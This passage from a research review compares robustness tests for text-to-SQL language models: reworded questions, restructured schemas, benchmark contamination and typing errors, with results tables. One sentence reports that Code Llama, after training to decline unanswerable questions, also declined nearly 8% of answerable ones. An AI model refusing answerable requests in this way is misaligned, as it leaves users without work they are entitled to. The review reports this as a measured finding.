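| Operation, implied by phrasing | 85.0 | 82.7 | 2.3 | 96.2 |
| Column, synonym | 71.0 | 57.2 | 13.8 | 77.7 |
| Column, implied by phrasing | 86.9 | 64.9 | 22.0 | 73.0 |
| Column, implied by an attribute | 58.8 | 56.3 | 2.5 | 82.9 |
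| Column, implied by a value | 82.9 | 69.4 | 13.5 | 81.7 |
| Value, synonym | 72.5 | 53.0 | 19.5 | 69.2 |
| Several at once | 74.4 | 57.1 | 17.3 | 72.8 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 79.6 | 78.3 | 1.3 | 96.1 |
| Comparison | 68.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Sort order | 79.2 | 74.5 | 4.7 | 92.1 |
| Number not stored | 83.2 | 77.1 | 6.1 | 92.7 |
| Stored text | 64.7 | 65.1 | −0.4 | 94.1 |
| Stored number | 86.3 | 85.1 | 1.2 | 98.3 |
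| Average of all sets | 76.6 | 65.9 | 10.7 | 83.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 14.0% overall and 50.7% on the hardest set. Both percentages are relative to the starting score, which fell 10.7 points from 76.6 overall and 45.0 points from 88.7 on the hardest set. The drops in points are the figures comparable with the gaps for Spider-Syn and Spider-DK.

The row for ordinary paraphrases is the most informative. These paraphrases came from the same language model and the same reviewers as the other question sets, and they often rearrange the whole sentence. PICARD lost only 1.3 points on them, so rewording was not difficult in itself. It lost much more when the new wording removed a direct reference to a column or a stored value, which fits the results from Spider-Syn. Wrong labels could account for some of the difference, since a paraphrase that replaces a column name is more likely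 to change the question's meaning than one that only adds "Show me your data on".

Storing equivalent content in a different form lowered accuracy the most. In one pair, the database stored singers' birth years instead of their ages. To find the youngest singer, the query had to sort by `birthyear` in descending order, but PICARD still sorted by `age`. It handled the same substitution correctly for a question about the youngest pet. In another pair, the pet type `dog` became a yes/no column, `is_dog`, and PICARD wrote `is_dog = 'D'`. When the database split singers' names into two columns, PICARD returned both for a question about "singer names". Parsers often failed on such questions in Spider-DK.

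PICARD had few problems with the query sets, where its average fell only from 76.3% to 74.0%. The largest loss was on numbers that are not stored in the database. For a question about the "3 youngest winners" in a tennis database, it correctly sorted by age and kept three rows:

`... ORDER BY winner_age LIMIT 3`

When the question asked for the "8 youngest winners", the model looked for winners whose age is 8. It had evidently not learned that a number before "youngest" sets how many rows to return, whatever the number is. The set has only 131 pairs, though, so the 6.1-point gap amounts to eight questions.

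### Model size, decoder order and value linking

Chang and colleagues also used the test sets to compare three sizes of T5, all fine-tuned on Spider. Average accuracy fell from 54.3% to 40.6% for T5-base, from 64.2% to 52.4% for T5-large and from 69.2% to 57.1% for T5-3B. The larger models kept more of their correct answers, with relative robustness accuracies of 66.9%, 76.4% and 78.5%. But most of that improvement came between base and large, and the drop in points was about the same for T5-large (11.8) and T5-3B (12.1).

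Dr.Spider also compared two kinds of decoder, the part of a model that writes the query. GraPPa's decoder works top-down, choosing the query's structure before filling in columns. SmBoP has the same encoder but works bottom-up, starting with columns and values and combining them into larger pieces. On the database sets, average exact match fell from 74.1% to 36.0% for GraPPa and from 72.7% to 45.8% for SmBoP. On the question sets, GraPPa lost slightly less than SmBoP, 15.5 points compared with 17.4. Chang and colleagues suggest that starting with columns teaches a model to match questions to databases better, while starting with structure helps it cope with rearranged sentences.

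The separate scores give only weak support for the first half of that explanation. Both models scored 49.4% when column names were replaced with synonyms, and they scored 53.3% and 54.1% when the names were abbreviated. Almost all of the difference comes from equivalent content, where GraPPa fell to 5.2% and SmBoP to 34.0%. If the bottom-up decoder were generally better at matching words to columns, it should also have done clearly better on renamed columns.

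The third comparison tested value linking, which searches the database for words in the question and adds any matching entries to the model's input. With this feature, T5-3B's relative robustness accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.7% on value synonyms and from 68.7% to 78.1% on columns implied by a value. Under exact match, which ignores values, it fell slightly on value synonyms, from 67.2% to 66.2%. The feature helped mainly by supplying the database's own spelling. Chang and colleagues believe the model also came to depend on a match to find the right column and did worse without one. Gan and colleagues found the same dependence when they removed name matching from RAT-SQL.

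### Models beyond PICARD

The researchers also tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on Spider. In *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to reason through a query clause by clause and another to correct its output. The table shows execution accuracy before and after the changes. The last column is for the best version of VCoT-SQL, which has seven billion parameters.

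| Sets | PICARD | Codex | VCoT-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database (3) | 78.9 → 55.0 | 72.6 → 60.7 | 87.0 → 73.5 |
| Question (9) | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 | 87.3 → 76.6 |
| Query (5) | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 | 86.6 → 84.2 |
| All (17) | 76.6 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 64.4 | 87.1 → 78.3 |

Codex handled changed databases better than PICARD did. Abbreviating column names lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.2 for PICARD, perhaps because code on GitHub is full of abbreviations. It did worse on questions that only imply a column, where its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 51.1%. Ordinary paraphrases, the control that barely affected PICARD, lowered Codex's accuracy by 6.9 points.

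VCoT-SQL scores much higher than PICARD on every set. Its gap on the database sets is also much smaller, at 13.5 points compared with 23.9, but its gap on the question sets is almost the same, at 10.7 points compared with 11.0. Over the three years between the two models, accuracy on the reworded questions rose by about as much as accuracy on the originals.

Other researchers use Dr.Spider to test repairs to the database itself. *EGREFINE* (2026), for example, presents a method for replacing unclear column names with better ones, and uses the abbreviation set to measure how much lost accuracy this restores.

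### Restructured databases: EvoSchema

Dr.Spider changes columns but leaves the tables as they are. Companies also split large tables, merge small ones and add new ones as their needs change. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes ten kinds of change to the databases in BIRD, five to columns (adding, removing, renaming, splitting and merging) and the same five to tables. The questions stay the same, and the gold queries change only where the new schema requires it.

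One question asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of patients with an albumin level below 3.5. The original database keeps patients and laboratory results in separate tables, so the query needs a `JOIN`, which combines rows from two tables that share an ID. If the tables are merged, a single one is enough:

`SELECT DISTINCT ID, SEX, Diagnosis FROM Patient_Laboratory WHERE ALB < 3.5`

If the laboratory table is instead split into three, the model has to work out which of them contains albumin.

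GPT-3.5 suggested new names and extra columns, and GPT-4 split and merged the tables and rewrote the queries. About 30% of the split and merged tables were of low quality, so five annotators with SQL experience checked and corrected the test items, which took roughly 175 hours. Renaming is easier to check automatically. *LuthorSQL* (2026) used a language model to rename every table and column in eight databases, and kept a question only if its rewritten gold query returned the original result, which all 177 queries did.

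Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder), first on BIRD's original training data and then on a mixture of original and altered schemas. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The table gives execution accuracy in percent, averaged here over the four open models.

| Change | Test items | Original training | Varied training | GPT-4 |
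|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 47 |
| Add columns | 846 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 46 |
| Remove unneeded columns | 1,076 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 47 |
| Rename columns | 947 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 45 |
| Split columns | 37 | 39.3 | 58.0 | 46 |
| Merge columns | 44 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 68 |
| Add tables | 1,014 | 39.0 | 56.3 | 48 |
| Rename tables | 1,063 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 47 |
| Split tables | 824 | 39.3 | 46.0 | 47 |
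| Merge tables | 569 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 45 |

(Removing a table always removes one that the question needs, so there is no correct query to score.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes to tables do more harm than changes to columns. For models trained on the original data, adding, splitting or merging tables lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 points, while adding, removing or renaming columns lowered it by at most 4. Renaming tables did as little harm, so the number and layout of the tables seem to matter more than their names. Splitting columns appears to do as much harm as splitting tables, but only 37 items test it.

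The rows also contain different questions, because the researchers had to invent data for the new databases and dropped any item whose gold query would not run. Merging tables requires a question that uses at least two tables, which probably excludes some of the easiest questions. Merging columns has the highest scores in the table, probably because its 44 questions were easy to begin with. The merging itself did not make the task easier.

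Adding tables caused the largest loss on a big set because the models had learned to join every table they were given. The original training data had shown them only the tables that each query needed. When Zhang and colleagues trained Code Llama with some irrelevant tables included, its F1 score for choosing the right tables on this set rose from 57.9 to 88.0, close to the 89.5 it reached after training on all the changes. The loss therefore came mostly from how the researchers had prepared the training data, and it is weak evidence of how well such models understand a schema.

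GPT-4 had not had that training, and its scores barely changed, though they started lower, partly because of the metric. When people judged a sample of answers to the unaltered questions, they marked 62% of GPT-4's answers and 65% of Code Llama's as correct, a much smaller difference than in execution accuracy. The same judges marked 55% to 57% of GPT-4's answers as correct when tables were added, split or merged. With about 200 questions in each sample, a fall of that size could be due to chance.

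### Does training on varied schemas help?

The two training columns in the table show the effect of varied training in EvoSchema. It raised accuracy by 17 points on added tables, 7 on split tables and 19 on split columns, though the last gain amounts to about seven questions for each model. Accuracy hardly improved on merged tables, and it fell slightly on the original schemas and the simpler column changes.

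The varied training set was nearly eight times as large as the original, but size alone can't explain the gains, since accuracy on unaltered schemas did not improve. A more serious limitation is that the training and test sets contain the same kinds of change, made in much the same way. The test databases were new to the models, but the experiment does not show whether a model trained on these changes would handle kinds of change absent from its training data.

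Merged tables seem to cause a different problem, because the model has to select from more columns, some with similar names. Code Llama usually identified the merged table, with an F1 score of 85.3 for tables, but its score for columns was 65.6, compared with 80.7 on the original schemas. Varied training, which included extra examples of merged tables, raised the column score only to 67.1.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach Code Llama to decline when a change had removed a table or column that the question needs. It did so in about 84% of such cases, but it also began to decline questions it could have answered, including nearly 8% of those on unaltered databases.

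### One set of facts, ten schemas

EvoSchema starts from an existing schema and alters it. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) started instead from a conceptual model, which describes the things in a domain and how they are related, without specifying tables. They derived ten schemas from one such model of a social media site, all holding the same invented data.

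The schemas differ mainly in how they store account types, lists and relationships. The site has several kinds of account, such as creators and subscribers, and some creators are also streamers. A designer can put all accounts in one table with a column for the type, give each level of the hierarchy its own table, or use separate tables for the most specific types and repeat the shared columns in each. A list, such as a tag's alternative names, can have its own table or be stored in a single column. A relationship, such as who produced a video, can also be a column or a separate table.

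The researchers asked each model the same 15 questions under every schema, ran its queries and counted how often two schemas gave the same result. They wrote no gold queries. They repeated the test with a retail business and, in some cases, newer models. The table shows average agreement between pairs of schemas, in percent.

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
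| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

These percentages measure agreement between pairs of answers, so a few odd answers can lower them more than they would lower an accuracy score. Ten schemas make 45 pairs. If a model gives the same answer under nine schemas and a different one under the tenth, nine of the 45 pairs disagree and agreement is 80%. Gemini's 81.6% is therefore about what one odd answer in ten would produce. DeepSeek's 33.9% is about what four odd answers in ten would produce, if they all differed from one another. However, a model that made the same mistake under every schema would score 100%.

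Some disagreements were clear errors. One question was how often consumers had viewed each creator's content. Under a schema with no separate table for creators, the model used the table of streamers, who are only some of the creators, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. Another question required Gemini to list the streamers who had hosted the most live streams. One schema kept live streams in the same table as other live content that had no host. Gemini's query did not exclude this other content, so the top "streamer" was an empty value with 2,000 streams.

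Other disagreements came from ambiguous questions. When asked how many clips were derived from each live stream, Claude included streams with no clips under one schema and left them out under another. Either could be what the user wanted. Kanchinadam and colleagues say that the retail questions were less ambiguous, which probably explains part of the higher agreement on them.

The researchers also did not ask a model the same question twice under one schema, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the schema from ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek answered a question about subscribers correctly under one schema and incorrectly under another, even though the relevant tables had the same structure in both, so some of the disagreement must have other causes.

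For the retail data, the researchers also gave the models the conceptual model and a description of how the schema represented it, and average disagreement fell to about 10%. This suggests that the models had often misunderstood what the tables represented, though few real databases come with such a description. Kanchinadam and colleagues propose using equivalent schemas as training data but have not tested this.

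### When the schema makes the query harder

Restructuring a database often requires a new gold query, more often than rewording a question does, and the new query may be harder to write. In *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation*, Kohita (2025) measured how models are affected by normalisation, which means dividing data into tables so that each fact appears only once. Kohita stored the same artificial data in one, two and three tables and gave eight language models simple requests, such as listing the records where a number is at least 3.

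Every model scored 100% with one table. Scores fell to 38–51% with two tables and 21–26% with three. The usual mistake was to write `JOIN` where the gold query has `LEFT JOIN`. An ordinary `JOIN` drops records with no match in the other table, which a `LEFT JOIN` keeps.

The request did not say whether to keep those records, so a model had to guess what the test expected. When Kohita put five solved examples in the prompt, scores with three tables rose to between 59% and 94%. Five examples are too few to teach a model how joins work, so most of the models must already have known how to write the query and only needed to see what the test expected. With more realistic data about flights, libraries and classes, the three-table scores were 30% to 68% without examples and 71% to 96% with them.

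Dividing the data did not always make the task harder. On a real database of academic papers, the models did better with normalised schemas when a question required counting or averaging. The less normalised versions repeated some of the data, and the models' queries often failed to allow for the duplicates.

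## Paraphrases, typing errors and translations given to large language models: SQL2NL, SPENCE and R-NL2SQL

Three recent challenge sets test whether large language models still write the right query when a user words the question differently. SQL2NL (2025) and SPENCE (April 2026) use paraphrases that other language models wrote, and R-NL2SQL (March 2026) adds typing errors, bad grammar and translation into Chinese. The gold queries stay the same, as in Spider-Syn. The models' results are harder to interpret than those of the older parsers because the models may have been trained on the benchmark.

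### Memory as a second explanation

Researchers trained parsers such as RAT-SQL on Spider's training questions and kept the development questions for testing. They cannot ensure this separation for a large language model trained on vast amounts of web text and code. Spider's development set is on GitHub, so a model's training data may have included both the questions and their gold queries, which is called contamination. If a model scores lower on reworded questions than on the originals, it may have a weak grasp of language, but it may also have memorised the original answers, which would make its original score too high.

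Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) considered this problem in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, where Codex reached 67.0% execution accuracy on Spider without fine-tuning. They gave Codex exact fragments of the GitHub file that holds the development questions and queries, and it did not reproduce any of the file. When they gave it a question without the schema, it scored only 8.3%. Codex also never abbreviated table names to `T1` and `T2`, as the gold queries do.

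These are good reasons to doubt that Codex was reproducing memorised answers, but a model can benefit from seeing test items in training even if it cannot reproduce them. Rajkumar and colleagues also argued that memorisation could not explain Codex's score of 60.2% on Spider-Realistic, which was not on GitHub. That argument is weaker because Spider-Realistic has the same gold queries as Spider.

A good score on paraphrases does not prove that a model is uncontaminated, since its training data may contain paraphrases too. Developers usually look for leaked test items by searching for shared strings of words, which can miss a reworded copy. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposes finding the training items most similar to each test item and then using a strong language model to check whether each is the same problem.

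In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half left out of training. A contaminated text-to-SQL model might likewise do well on questions it had never seen in any wording, if they came from the same benchmark.

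### SQL2NL: questions written from the gold query

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, wanted to vary the wording without making schema linking harder. They gave a language model a schema and a gold query, but not the original question, and asked for ten differently worded questions that the query would answer. Because the prompt includes the schema, the model tends to use the table and column names, which Spider-Syn removes from its questions.

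The researchers did this for 1,000 questions from Spider's development set and had the same model translate the 10,000 new questions back into SQL. The table gives execution accuracy in percent. Llama is Meta's family of open models.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 66.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
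| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 42.5 | 20.4 |

Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that small models cope worse with paraphrases. But each model answered only the paraphrases it had written itself, so the smallest Llama may have lost points for writing worse paraphrases as well as for answering them less accurately. A fair comparison would give all four models the same questions.

The wrong queries rarely looked like failures of schema linking, so most of the lost answers must have another cause. The researchers divided the rate of missing and extra tables and columns in the wrong queries by the rate in the right ones. This ratio averaged 9.9 for the paraphrases and 13.7 for the original questions, so the paraphrases had made the schema easier to match, as intended.

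One possible explanation is the quality of the paraphrases. One Spider question asks for the maker and year of the earliest car, but none of the five paraphrases printed in the paper asks for the year. A model that answers any of them correctly will return one column instead of the gold query's two and be marked wrong. Another question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. The paper presents "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" as an equivalent paraphrase, but it doesn't specify which columns to return.

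Safarzadeh and colleagues describe a way to correct the scores using human ratings of the paraphrases, but they replaced the ratings with an automatic check. The check turns the original question and its paraphrase into vectors and measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical. Experts found that paraphrases scoring above 0.6 kept their meaning, and more than 98% of paraphrases scored above that. The question that lost its year scored 0.53, so the check can catch such cases. However, a paraphrase can omit one requested column and still be very similar to the original overall.

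An experiment with GPT-4o mini also suggests that the paraphrases varied in difficulty. With one attempt, the model correctly answered 76.0% of the original questions and 67.1% of the paraphrases. It got at least one answer right for 81.3% of questions when given ten attempts at the original wording, and for 84.6% when given one attempt at each of ten paraphrases. The typical paraphrase was harder than the original, but the best of the ten was often clearer.

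The losses were also concentrated in one kind of query. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74.8% to 46.8% on queries with an `ORDER BY` clause, but only from 77.8% to 72.5% on the rest. Queries with this clause make up 22% of the set but account for about 60% of the lost answers. A general weakness with language would probably have lowered accuracy more evenly. A question written from a sorting query may easily lose a detail, such as the required order or a column to show beside the top result, but the paper does not test this.

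Paraphrases that people have reviewed seem to reduce performance less, since PICARD and Codex lost less on Dr.Spider's ordinary paraphrases. Large language models may still be more sensitive to wording than parsers fine-tuned on Spider. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, found that Dr.Spider's reworded questions affected ChatGPT more than any of the fine-tuned models they compared it with.

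On BIRD, paraphrasing lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only about 2 points (a weighted average of the published scores), and raised it by 1.8 points on queries that sort results. The next study investigated why paraphrasing lowered scores so much less on BIRD than on Spider.

### SPENCE: paraphrases ranked by distance

*SPENCE*, by largely the same team at Oracle, tests whether memorisation is the reason. If a model has memorised questions, its accuracy should fall as their wording moves further from the original. The fall should be steeper on older benchmarks, which have had more time to get into training data.

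The researchers had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question in the development sets of Spider, SParC, CoSQL and BIRD. In the SParC and CoSQL conversations, they changed only the last question. They ranked each set of ten by tree edit distance, which compares the grammatical structure of two sentences. A program parses each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. The distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other.

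For example, the paper compares "How many singers do we have?" with "How many singers are recorded in the database?" Turning the first question into the second takes three replacements ("do", "we" and "have" become "are", "recorded" and "in") and two insertions ("the" and "database"), so the distance is five if every edit counts as one.

Of the ten paraphrases, rank 1 is the closest to the original question and rank 10 the most distant. The ranks are relative, so one question's tenth paraphrase may be closer to its original than another question's third. An automatic similarity check removed paraphrases whose meaning seemed to have changed, so some questions had no paraphrase at some ranks. The researchers therefore compared each rank only with the originals of the questions that still had a paraphrase at that rank. All six models they tested answered the same paraphrases, unlike in SQL2NL.

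To summarise the trend, they used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Take every pair of ranks and check whether the more distant paraphrase has the higher accuracy (concordant) or the lower (discordant), relative to the originals. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose accuracy changes by −2, −5, −4 and −9 points at ranks 1 to 4. The four ranks make six pairs. Accuracy is lower at the more distant rank in five of them and higher in one (ranks 2 and 3), so τ = (1 − 5) / 6 ≈ −0.67. A τ of −1 means accuracy falls at every step, and a τ near 0 means accuracy has no consistent trend.

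| Benchmark | Released | Accuracy relative to the originals | Mean τ | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Lower from rank 1; every model down by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8–10 | −0.89 | −0.96 to −0.78 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Level or slightly higher at first, lower from rank 4; some models down by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8–10 | −0.76 | −0.87 to −0.64 |
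| CoSQL | October 2019 | Slightly higher at first for most models, lower from about rank 6 | −0.71 | −0.78 to −0.64 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | Close to zero at every rank | −0.35 | −0.47 to −0.11 |

The order of the benchmarks by τ matches their order by age. The July 2026 conference version of *SPENCE* concludes that Spider is the most likely to have leaked and that BIRD "appears largely uncontaminated".

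Tau measures how steadily scores decline, but not how much. For example, losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points would give a τ of −1. The losses in points are therefore better evidence that Spider and BIRD differ. On BIRD, the 95% confidence interval for τ includes zero for five of the six models.

### Testing the inference to contamination

The researchers checked several other explanations for the decline. Distant paraphrases were hardly longer than close ones. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. The trend was the same when they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random. They also read several cases where a model answered the original correctly but not the paraphrase, and found no broken links to the schema.

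They also generated the Spider paraphrases with Llama 4 Maverick instead of GPT-5. Accuracy again fell with rank, so the decline was not limited to GPT-5's paraphrases, but it was smaller. At rank 10, the three models in this test lost 6.2, 7.9 and 8.0 points, compared with more than 10 on GPT-5's paraphrases. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on which model writes the paraphrases.

People compared 300 of the Spider paraphrases with their originals, 100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10. They judged more than 85% equivalent, and the proportion did not vary systematically with rank. Up to 15% had therefore changed at least partly in meaning. The models in the Llama 4 test answered about 77% of the original questions correctly. If they lost every correct answer on the 15% whose meaning had changed, accuracy would fall by 11 or 12 points, about as much as the whole loss at the far ranks.

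If bad paraphrases were equally common at every rank, they could not explain why accuracy keeps falling from rank to rank. But with 100 pairs per rank, the difference between two ranks has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase in bad paraphrases.

The paper's examples include both real errors and correct answers counted as errors. One Spider question asks for the distinct countries of singers over 20. The third-ranked paraphrase asks for the "unique countries", and the model's query didn't remove duplicates, which is a real error because the paraphrase still asks for each country once. The eighth-ranked paraphrase asks "how many unique countries" the singers come from. The model correctly returned the number, but the gold query returns a list.

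On BIRD, paraphrases could make a question easier. One original asks about schools under the Elementary School District, which the database stores as code 52. Most paraphrases of it give the code, because GPT-5 was given the gold query, which contains it. BIRD supplies such codes in separate notes, but including the code in the question saves the model a step. In the earlier SQL2NL paper, Safarzadeh and colleagues had predicted that this kind of rewriting would help with vague questions but not clear ones. BIRD's questions are vaguer than Spider's, so results on BIRD could stay level after paraphrasing even if both benchmarks had appeared equally often in the models' training data.

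Paraphrasing also changes the meaning of some BIRD questions. All ten printed paraphrases of a question about "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County leave out the type of school. The human study covered only Spider, so nobody has measured how often this happens on BIRD, or whether losses from such omissions offset gains from questions that reveal more of the query.

The researchers reply to such objections that BIRD has the most complex structure of the four benchmarks, so a general weakness with paraphrases should have hurt performance there at least as much. This is a fair point, but it assumes that wording matters more when queries are harder. Llama 3.3 70B gets only about 55% of the original BIRD questions right, and many of its failures may have other causes, such as unfamiliar data, that rewording does not affect.

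The comparison by age also rests on fewer than four independent benchmarks. Yu and colleagues made Spider, SParC and CoSQL within 13 months, so the contrast is mainly between one research group's work and BIRD. All six models came out in 2024 or later, by which time BIRD was also public.

The paper defines contamination as unusual stability on close paraphrases followed by a sharp fall on distant ones. The Spider results do not fit this definition very well either, because accuracy falls from the first rank. The SParC results come closer. On SParC and CoSQL, the models scored slightly higher on some close paraphrases than on the originals, which is odd if they had memorised the original wording.

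*SPENCE* gives good evidence that accuracy on Spider depends on how a question is phrased. Its evidence about the cause is much weaker, because the researchers did not inspect any model's training data. They acknowledge that the link with benchmark age is only a correlation and that the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and style.

### Termite: a benchmark kept off the web

A more direct approach is to compare Spider with questions that a model could not have seen. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues built Termite for this purpose in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024). It has ten handmade databases and 202 questions, in files encrypted so that web crawlers cannot read them. The databases are similar in size to Spider's, with about four tables each and between five and six columns per table.

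To check that the Spider and Termite questions were equally hard, the researchers asked ten people who knew SQL to choose the correct query from three options. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. This is only rough evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because scores that high leave little room for a difference to appear and choosing a query is easier than writing one.

Ranaldi and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5 remembered Spider's databases. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked the model to fill them in. It recovered 33.4% of the hidden names on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. It restored every hidden name in two of Spider's databases, while its best result on any Termite database was 44%. A model can guess some names from the rest of the table, so the difference could partly reflect more predictable names in Spider, but the model's perfect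 recovery in two databases suggests that it may have remembered them.

Next, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the queries. They repeated the test after removing the sample rows and the foreign keys, which record how tables connect. They reasoned that a model that had already learned a database would lose less accuracy without this information. The table shows average test-suite accuracy in percent.

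| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Spider, information removed | Termite, information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-3.5 did much better on Spider's easy and hard questions. Accuracy varied widely between databases, but these two differences are a little over twice their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on medium questions could be due to chance, and there was no difference on the hardest.

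The results with less information are mixed. As the researchers expected, accuracy on easy questions fell by 12 points on Termite and not at all on Spider. On medium questions, however, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The missing connections between tables cannot explain the fall on easy questions, which use only one table. The missing sample rows are a more likely cause.

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination leads to overestimates of GPT-3.5's ability. Their case is stronger than the case from paraphrases because it includes a direct test of what the model has memorised. However, they still compare two datasets by different authors, which creates the same difficulty that Suhr and colleagues faced when they moved a parser from Spider to older benchmarks. Their case also covers only one model, though small pilot tests suggested a similar effect in GPT-4.

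The column test also suggests that a model may remember a database's structure, which paraphrasing cannot detect. Rewording a question leaves the database unchanged, so such a model keeps its advantage. Its scores could stay level across all ten of SPENCE's ranks and still be too high.

### R-NL2SQL: typing errors, grammar and translation

Many real questions, unlike careful paraphrases, are not in well-written English. *LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents R-NL2SQL, a benchmark built to test less tidy input. It distinguishes surface noise, which corrupts the letters, from linguistic variation, which changes the grammar, wording or language. One example starts from a question asking in which year the two most common causes of traffic accidents differed from those in other years.

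| Change | Part of the altered question |
|---|---|
| **Surface noise** | |
| Letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard | "wtre thv two mosb sommou causes" |
| Adjacent letters swapped | "In which eyar weer the two" |
| Random capitals | "wHich yEAr weRe tHe tWO" |
| Spaces added or removed | "In whichy earwere t h e" |
| **Linguistic variation** | |
| Word endings and forms changed | "the two most commoner causes of traffic accident" |
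| Past tense | "In which year was the two" |
| Future tense | "In which year will be the two" |
| Translated into Chinese and back | "different from other years" |
| Translated into Chinese | (the whole question in Chinese) |

The researchers applied these changes in two settings. In the single-pass setting, tested on 200 questions from Spider's development set, a model picks out the relevant tables and columns and then writes the query without running anything. In the agentic setting, tested on 135 questions from a version of Spider 2.0, a model can explore the database, run a query, read the result or error message and try again.

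The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, along with the older GPT-4.1. The models' answers varied even at temperature zero, so every score is an average of five runs. GPT-4.1 reached only 12% to 15% as an agent, and the researchers left it out of the full set of agent tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results describe the leading systems of early 2026.

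The models performed well under several of the changes. In the single-pass setting, typing errors, translation into Chinese, and translation into Chinese and back caused the largest losses. Random capitals and stray spaces had little effect on agents, which lost most from the two kinds of translation and the altered word endings. Tu and colleagues conclude that surface noise does more harm to single-pass systems and linguistic variation does more harm to agents.

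That contrast is plausible. An agent that misreads a misspelled name can find the right one in the tables, but it cannot learn from the database that it has misunderstood the question. However, the two settings also use different questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Spider 2.0's tasks are longer and much harder, and a long question may contain enough intact words to make up for a few misspelled ones. Separating the two causes would require running agents and single-pass systems on the same questions, but the researchers considered Spider too easy for agents and Spider 2.0 too hard for single-pass systems.

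A further test, run only on the agents, altered one sentence of each question instead of all of them. This reduced the harm from linguistic changes much more than the harm from surface noise, which supports the claim that wording matters more for agents. But with 135 questions, each one is worth 0.7 points, and running the same questions five times does not enlarge the sample.

Evidence from other tasks is consistent with this. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested agents built on ten language models with about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions from three benchmarks. It compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes of presentation, such as reordering, new formatting and added distractions, and matched the two groups for how much they altered the text. Paraphrases and synonyms made answers inconsistent 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did, or 11.1 points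 more often when the Qwen family of models was excluded. The measure counts any changed answer, including a wrong one that becomes right, so it does not show how much accuracy fell.

The agent results also fit poorly with SPENCE's explanation that models are more sensitive to wording on older benchmarks because they have memorised them. If so, rewording should do little harm on Spider 2.0, which dates from 2024, a year after BIRD. Translation and changed word endings differ from GPT-5's paraphrases, so this does not refute the explanation, but it does suggest that models can be sensitive to wording without having memorised a benchmark.

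Tu and colleagues also tested agents on the original questions with extra, unrelated databases in the working environment. Accuracy fell for both models, and fell further when the extra databases had names similar to that of the right one, such as `E_commerce` beside `electronic_sales`.

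## Short programming tasks reworded: variants of HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks, each with the first line of a function, a description of what it should do and some worked examples. MBPP has 974 tasks, 427 of which its makers checked by hand. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that descriptions average 18 words in MBPP and 47 in HumanEval.

Both benchmarks judge a program by running it on unit tests, which are sample inputs paired with the correct outputs. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and calculate

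pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 40% and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The results below are all for pass@1 unless stated otherwise.

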